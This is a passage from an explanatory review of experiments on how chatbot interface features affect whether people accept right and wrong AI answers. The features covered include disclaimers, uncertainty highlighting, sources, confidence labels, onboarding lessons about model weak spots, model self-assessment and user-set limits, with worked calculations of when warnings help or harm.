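Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so those who read the reminder to verify could do little except think again. In the experiment on hedges, people could look up the answer. This may be why a hedge with no information in it helped in that experiment, while the more elaborate devices in Bo and colleagues' study mostly reduced reliance.

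Disclaimers may also lose their effect with repetition, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants each saw one only four times, whereas a regular chatbot user sees the same line every day. Most users also learn nothing new from it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, found that the public is well aware that AI makes mistakes. A disclaimer can remind people to check answers, but it doesn't identify which ones need checking.

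### What coloured words mean

Highlighting looks more promising because it differs from one answer to the next, but a word's probability does not measure how likely a claim is to be true. If a model splits its probability between "big" and "large", each will get a low probability, although either word would do. The model can also give a high probability to the wrong year.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing a model's uncertainty to 192 people answering medical questions. Again the model was right half the time, and people could follow links or search the web.

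Marking individual words raised acceptance of right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and of wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. Highlighting had the opposite effect on the law questions. Perhaps readers assume that an answer with only a few dark patches has been checked and found mostly sound. A single score for the whole answer had no significant effect on acceptance.

Another group saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a score for each step. They accepted about as many right and wrong answers as people with no scores, but they checked less. They opened a link for 31.8% of answers instead of 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. This is risky because models often express high confidence in wrong answers. None of the three displays significantly improved accuracy.

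*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans, in which highlighting lowered trust in AI search results even when green marks for high certainty appeared alongside orange ones for low certainty. People who saw highlighted results also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the page. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people whose answers had individual words marked did not click on significantly fewer links or do significantly fewer web searches.

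### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of the two. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious model, which was right on four. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links, with both or with neither:

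| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between those two effects was statistically significant (p = .002), although the rise for right answers alone was not. When half of the model's answers were right, people got 44.5% of the questions right without explanations or sources, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both.

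In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, when guessing would have been right half the time. On such questions, the wrong answer sounds more plausible. People asking everyday questions will more often have a good hunch to compare with the model's answer, so sources may make less difference there.

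The links helped even though few people used them. Participants opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Yazan and colleagues found a similar division between people who always looked things up and people who never did. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them and 19.5% when there were no links. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, but they still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

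An explanation may also make people less inclined to look at the evidence. People accepted wrong answers 68.2% of the time with sources alone and 76.9% of the time when an explanation was added. In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), people opened the underlying evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, though they went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate.

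Explanations did have one advantage, in that some contained signs that the answer was wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. An interface could point out such contradictions, but this helps only if they are more common with wrong answers than with right ones. That was true here, where no explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, but not in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

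### Links that nobody opens

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links can do harm when the sources are worse. Li and Aral showed one group search results with references, which were valid for some searches and invented, broken or wrong for others. Both kinds of reference raised trust in the answer by about the same amount. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, and that trust was lower when people checked them. Liao and Sundar's verification button likewise lowered trust in false health information only among people who clicked it.

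These results are compatible with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found for sources. A link makes an answer look more credible to everyone, but gives evidence only to readers who follow it, and only if the page is relevant. A model that cites papers from memory, and makes up a third of them, gains credibility without supplying evidence. Many answers in recorded conversations did the same by appealing to experts or research without giving a web address.

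However, the studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues measured trust, which can change without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a small trial of an interface that matched each claim in an answer to its evidence. People trusted the model less but relied on it about as much as before.

### Confidence labels

Users say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-play and entertainment.

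The survey also asked why people double-check answers, and respondents could choose several reasons. The most common were wanting accurate information for themselves (58.5%) and wanting to be sure before passing it on (52.2%). Fewer (38.9%) said they checked because the subject was important or the stakes were high, which suggests that stakes matter to many users, though most did not select this reason. Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verified answers, and only 39 said they never did.

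In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer could be right or wrong. Some participants saw a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence with source icons. Others saw source icons alone or no indicator.

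People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence marking therefore influenced their judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. The effect of the marking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, or between the three topics. Participants trusted the medical answers least, whatever the indicator. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

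The ratings may have had so little effect because people had nothing to decide and no reason to study the screenshot. Warren and colleagues measured impressions, so their results don't show how many people would have followed the wrong dose. Their interviews with eight users suggest that people also interpret confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source, and one assumed that a confident chatbot had already double-checked, which would give a user a reason to check less.

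### When a warning makes decisions worse

Most of these devices made people accept fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, so whether they help depends on how many of each there are. Suppose people normally accept 90% of a model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A warning lowers these figures to 75% and 50%, a fall of 15 points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the (invented) results are:

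| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers no longer accepted | Right answers no longer accepted | Change in good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 75 | +25 |
| 80% | 40 | 120 | −80 |
| 90% | 20 | 135 | −115 |
| 98% | 4 | 147 | −143 |

If a is the model's accuracy, the change in the percentage of good decisions is

**20(1 − a) − 15a = 20 − 35a**

This is zero when a is about 57%. The warning helps when a is lower and does harm when a is higher, even though it slightly widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

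The impersonal hedges come close to this example, lowering acceptance of right answers by 11.7 points and of wrong ones by 15.2. They too would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. The first-person hedges would stop helping above about 74%. In the trials of hedges, highlighting and sources that measured acceptance, the AI was right about half the time, which is unusually favourable to any device that makes people more suspicious.

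The same arithmetic applies in reverse to features that make people less suspicious. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the richest interface raised acceptance of right advice from 67.8% to 77.4% and of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%. Decisions improved overall because the AI was right on 75% of trials. If it had been right on only 40%, the same changes in acceptance would have made decisions about 1 percentage point less accurate.

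Counting decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, but a warning can be worthwhile even if it blocks more right answers than wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, the warning in the example stops people from accepting 20 wrong answers and 135 right ones. It is worthwhile if rejecting a wrong answer saves more than 6.75 times as much as rejecting a right one wastes. For the contract figure from earlier, acting on an error wastes 100 minutes and finding the figure by hand takes 2. Rejecting a wrong figure therefore saves 98 minutes and rejecting a right one wastes 2, a ratio of 49, so the warning would be worthwhile even at 98% accuracy. If an error wasted only 5 minutes, the ratio would be 1.5, and the warning would do harm whenever the model was right more than two-thirds of the time.

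### What happens as models improve

A warning on every answer thus becomes harder to justify as models get better, except where errors are very damaging. Flagging only the doubtful answers also gets harder. Suppose a tool flags 90% of invented references and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 200 references in 1,000 are invented, it will flag 180 of those and 80 real ones, so most flags will be correct. If only 20 are invented, it will flag 18 of those and 98 real ones, so about five in six flags will be false alarms.

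Existing programs that look for invented citations would raise mostly false alarms if such citations were rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of these programs, calculates that if 2% of citations were invented, one flag in 6 to 10 from the best programs would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive ones.

Such flags can still be useful if people treat them as a list of things to check. In the example, someone who looked up the 116 flagged references would find 18 of the 20 invented ones without looking up the other 884. Deleting every flagged reference would also remove 98 real ones. After a run of false alarms, however, people may stop checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping supervisors vigilant requires more pay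 as an AI becomes more accurate.

Quicker checks avoid much of this trouble, because a check that takes seconds doesn't require anyone to reject a good answer. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at a fixed rate, about 0.85% in his example. A more accurate language model saves this worker time, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate falls below that figure. But if an interface cut the average time needed to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5, the rate would fall to about 0.42%.

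This is a reason to show the relevant passage from a source beside the claim it supports, as some of the people interviewed by Warren and colleagues requested. With only a link, readers have to search the whole page, and several interviewees admitted they might not bother.

### What a trial across several tasks would add

These trials used admission-test questions, jars of beans, medical facts, trivia and search results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on overreliance has mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong options. People use models for many other tasks, and the one trial here that measured reliance on two quite different tasks got different results for each. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a trial of techniques meant to make people think harder during AI-assisted writing, also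 found that people's accuracy in judging the AI's output varied substantially from task to task.

A better trial would give the same people tasks that differ in how they can be checked, such as a fact, a summary, a short program and a slogan. Each device would appear on every task, and participants could check answers as they normally do. If devices work mainly by prompting a check, a disclaimer should help with the program, which is easy to test, and do little for the summary, which takes much longer to check. If they work mainly by making people warier, acceptance of right and wrong answers should fall by similar amounts on all four tasks.

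The researchers would also need to vary the model's accuracy. Results from a model that is right half the time can be recalculated for a more accurate one, as in the example above, but only if people treat each answer the same way when errors are rare. To test this, the researchers would need to give some participants a model that is right about 95% of the time. That would be expensive, because collecting 200 wrong answers would take 4,000 answers for each combination of task and device. With four tasks and three devices, plus a group with no device, the total would be 64,000 answers.

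## Interfaces that tell users which tasks a model does badly

An interface could warn people before they give a model a task, rather than when it answers, by telling them which kinds of request the model handles badly. They could then do those tasks another way or plan to check the result. This helps only if they can recognise those tasks and have a better way of doing them.

### Fuller warnings about health questions

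Most chatbots display a single line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that line with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. Of these, 116 saw only the standard line. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which described one risk, showed a bad answer to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it.

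The cards came in four versions. Each covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how models work (for example, that they generate text by probability).

Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, one for each health task, and rated how comfortable they would feel using a language model and an ordinary search engine for that task. The researchers subtracted the rating for search from the rating for the model. The table shows how much lower the result was among people who had read any of the cards:

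| Task | Example conversation | Shift away from the model (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | A blood test suggests pre-diabetes | 0.29 | .006 |
| Therapeutic support | Months of low mood | 0.25 | .055 |
| Emotional companionship | Loneliness after moving to a new city | 0.07 | .596 |
| Help with a condition | Knee pain from arthritis | 0.30 | .008 |
| Healthy living | Eating badly in the evenings | 0.11 | .441 |

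Emotional companionship was the only task for which people preferred a model to search in all five groups. Medical questions ranked lowest.

There is only weak evidence that the cards taught people to distinguish between tasks, because the researchers tested each shift separately and did not test whether the shifts differed. The 95% confidence intervals for medical questions (0.08 to 0.50) and companionship (−0.14 to 0.26) overlap, so the cards may have had about the same effect on both.

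The cards lowered average trust in models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones (p = .021), while explaining how models work made no clear difference (p = .071). But people's confidence in deciding when to use a model barely changed (3.97 with the standard line versus 3.85 with the cards). Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

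Among participants who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought both ratings closer to those of people who knew more. Only the more knowledgeable participants became more confident with the cards, though this result was exploratory and the knowledge test had just two questions.

None of this shows whether the cards led to better decisions. Participants didn't ask their own questions or act on the answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether they relied on the model correctly. Moving from a chatbot to a search engine improves a medical decision only if the search finds something better, and the researchers told participants that search results could come from Reddit and YouTube as well as official sources. A fall in confidence could be an improvement for someone who had been too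 sure. Preferring a model as a companion isn't necessarily a mistake, because a list of web pages is a poor substitute for conversation. To measure correct reliance, the researchers would need to give people questions with known answers, let them choose between the two tools and record what they did with the results.

### How a program can find a model's weak spots

The cards described risks that apply to language models in general. A more precise warning would name the kinds of task that one particular model gets wrong. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote a program called IntegrAI that looks for such tasks and turns them into rules for users. It works as follows:

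1. Researchers collect tasks with known answers. For each one they record the AI's answer, what people answer alone, and whether people who can see the AI's answer use it.
2. The program converts each task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar tasks are close together.
3. It searches for a region, meaning a group of neighbouring tasks, where one rule ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would remove the most errors. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same rule should be best for most of the tasks in it.
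4. It adds the region to a list, works out which errors remain, and searches for another.
5. A language model reads 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and describes what sets the region apart.
6. The program finds the outside task that best fits this description and the inside task that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and asks for a new description, then repeats the step.

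The last step corrects descriptions that are too broad. In one illustration, the region contained pictures of empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that the roads were empty. After the program added a picture of a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model revised the description to specify a clear and uncongested highway.

The quantity that the third step maximises is the gain from a rule. For a region N, it is

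**Σ (loss from what people do now − loss from following the rule)**

where the sum covers every task in N. Suppose a region has 100 questions, of which the AI gets 40% right and people get 70% right alone. If people now use the AI for 80 of them, chosen without regard to which it gets right, they will answer 32 + 14 = 46 correctly. Under the rule "ignore the AI" they would answer 70 correctly, so the gain is 24. A region where the AI is bad but people already ignore it has no gain, and the program won't waste a lesson on it.

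Users then learn the rules in a series of short lessons, which Mozannar and colleagues call onboarding. In each lesson, the user tries an example, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the rule for the whole region, along with more examples. At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### What the lessons achieved

The lessons improved accuracy on one of two tasks. When people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system, they were right 77.2% of the time without lessons and 82.6% with them (p = .042). When they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, they were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. Displaying the rules beside the exam questions, without lessons, seemed to lower accuracy (69.8%), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

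A likely reason is that people working alone did worse than the model. They got 52.8% of the exam questions right, while GPT-3.5 got 72.9%, so someone who correctly ignored the model on a hard question could still get it wrong. With the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally good, so knowing which to believe was more useful. Everyone in the experiment had also seen a card with facts about the AI, including its accuracy, so the results measure only what the lessons added.

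In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested behaviour descriptions, which state how well an AI does on a certain type of item and appear whenever the user reaches an item of that type. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some also saw descriptions for two groups of items on which the AI was right only 40% and 20% of the time.

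On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone, but not on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. They did not do significantly better on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions, the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

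People who saw only the AI's answers did badly at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart, and adding the descriptions brought accuracy back up. For hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the description gave the AI's accuracy as 20%. Each review was either genuine or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time, but the descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy on these reviews. It may not be enough to tell people that an answer is probably wrong without also telling them what to do about it.

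### Testing the lessons again with language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with GPT-3.5. They first checked whether language models have weak spots worth teaching, using two measures for groups of questions. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

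Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 60 of the 1,000 involve converting units. If it gets 24 of those 60 wrong and 36 right, the group has a coverage of 24% (its share of all the errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (wrong answers divided by right ones). A user who learns not to use the model for conversions will avoid 24 errors but lose 36 right answers.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching users about if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the questions wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, so a user who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still encounter almost nine-tenths of the model's errors.

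The models therefore had weak spots, but programs had trouble finding them. On a five-point scale of how well the descriptions matched the known weak spots, the method from Mozannar and colleagues never scored above 3.25. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often did better, scoring close to 4 for some models.

The researchers then repeated the lessons with 20 people, using the original questions and rules for GPT-3.5, but measured whether participants could predict when the model would be wrong. Eighteen of the 20 improved. This suggests that the original experiment missed a real effect, because a person can know that a model will fail without knowing the right answer. However, participants saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no comparison group that went without them. The participants were doctoral students in language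 technology and their friends.

Participants improved on average but got much worse in some subjects. Their success at predicting the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. They seem to have applied some rules to questions the rules didn't cover. A short list of weak spots is easy to remember, but people still have to decide whether their question fits one of them.

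### Whether a model can give the warning itself

Lessons about what a model does badly take time to prepare, so it would help if the model could estimate its chance of success before starting a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to make this estimate for 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this.

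Barkan and colleagues also offered models nine contracts in sequence, each paying a dollar for a working program and costing a dollar for a faulty one. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept fewer contracts and made more money, while GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of success, so their mistakes came from inaccurate estimates. On longer tasks, where a model could revise its estimate after each step, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

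Later tests have found the same problem in newer models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at command-line tasks. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models could either answer a question or pass it on. Every model kept more questions than it could answer, and some kept nearly all of them. A warning system built on such a model would rarely warn anyone, and users might take the lack of a warning to mean that the model can do the task.

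The estimates can still be useful for ranking tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved nine (10.3%):

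| Model's stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The AUC was 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap between 61.7% and 10.3% is probably larger than it would be for ordinary requests. Choosing only the problems that look most promising tends to select those whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

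An interface could correct for overconfidence by displaying the model's past success rate instead of its stated chance of success. For a stated chance of 80–89%, the user would see 38%. However, someone has to measure those success rates for each kind of task. The 38% comes from three successes in eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

Asking a model for a single confidence score may not be the best method either. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models for several kinds of self-assessment on 38 tasks. A model's estimate of the effort required best predicted failure on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. Its ratings of its ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mainly involved retrieving information.

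Models are especially poor at describing their weaknesses in general terms. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how well they would do in various exam subjects. The models' predictions had a correlation of only .06 with their actual results, though this rose to .43 when they could see the exact questions. The average of other models' measured results was a much better predictor, with a correlation of .83. A chatbot that assesses itself should therefore do so after the user has typed a request. Test results are a far better source than the model's own account for a general list of weak subjects.

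### Limits that users set for themselves

People could also set their own limits on what a chatbot may do and have the chatbot enforce them. Someone might tell it never to give a reference without a link, or never to answer questions about doses. The students who ruled out certain uses had to rely on their own willpower, which is weakest when they are tired or short of time.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 12 of 22 participants wanted to set limits on a companion chatbot, such as telling it not to change the subject until they were ready. These limits concern how a conversation feels, and the interviews don't show whether limits would stop anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

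A limit blocks some right answers along with the wrong ones. It also takes effort to set up, and the chatbot has to detect which requests it covers. Suppose a right reference saves the user 10 minutes and a made-up one wastes 30. A ban on requests for references then saves time only if the model makes up more than 25% of them. At 35%, each request loses 4 minutes on average (0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 30), so the ban is worthwhile. If a new release cuts the rate to 10%, each request would save 6 minutes on average, and the same ban would do harm.

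The most serious problem with any fixed rule about what a model does badly, including the lessons described above, is that the next release can make it outdated, and someone who obeys it won't see the improvement. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this is less of a problem for some kinds of rule. In their tests, only about 4% of the reliable variation in which exam subjects were hard was specific to one model, so the same subjects may well be hardest for a new model. But a rule depends on the error rate as well as the ranking, so references could remain a model's worst task and still become accurate enough to use.

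One remedy would be for the chatbot to report the new error rate after each release and ask whether the user wants to keep the limit. The developer would have to publish error rates by task. Limits that people set to protect their privacy or practise a skill wouldn't need this check, because they don't depend on how often the model is wrong.

None of these studies has tested whether letting users set enforced limits improves reliance. A trial could let half of its participants set such limits, then follow all participants through at least one change of model. It would have to count both the wrong answers people avoided and the right answers they gave up. It should also record who sets limits, since the people who most need them may see no reason to set them.

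### Models whose failures people can predict

Developers could try to make a model's failures easier to learn instead of teaching people where it fails. Cabrera and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others in which people worked best with AI systems whose errors followed a simple rule and did not vary at random. This predictability is close to what Anthis and colleagues call clarity, a property that calculators have.

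A model may have to do less to be predictable. For example, one model might get 950 of 1,000 requests right, with its 50 errors scattered where nobody can spot them. Another might get only 920 right, but with all 80 errors in one category that users can recognise, such as questions about images. Users of the second model do those 80 tasks by hand and act on no errors. If h is the time each task takes by hand and L is the time lost by acting on an error, users of the first model lose 50L and users of the second spend 80h. The less accurate model is better whenever L is more than 1.6 times h.

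A new release can also undo this benefit. Cabrera and colleagues, citing another of Bansal's papers, note that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy but introduce errors on tasks that people had learned to trust it with. To prevent this, a developer might have to hold back an improvement or confine the new model's errors to tasks the old one already did badly. Confining the errors is difficult because developers often find that fixing one fault causes others. It would be easier to have the chatbot decline a whole category of requests, which amounts to a limit set by the developer.

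The experiments by Bansal and others also predate today's chatbots, and a general-purpose model handles far more kinds of request than the systems they studied. Researchers could run a direct test by giving each participant one of two assistants with the same error rate, one with scattered errors and one whose errors all fell in a recognisable category. After a few weeks, they would replace each assistant with a more accurate one that failed on different requests. If people with the predictable assistant acted on fewer errors than the other group at first but more after the change, developers would have to weigh the benefit of a pattern users can learn against how long they could keep that pattern.
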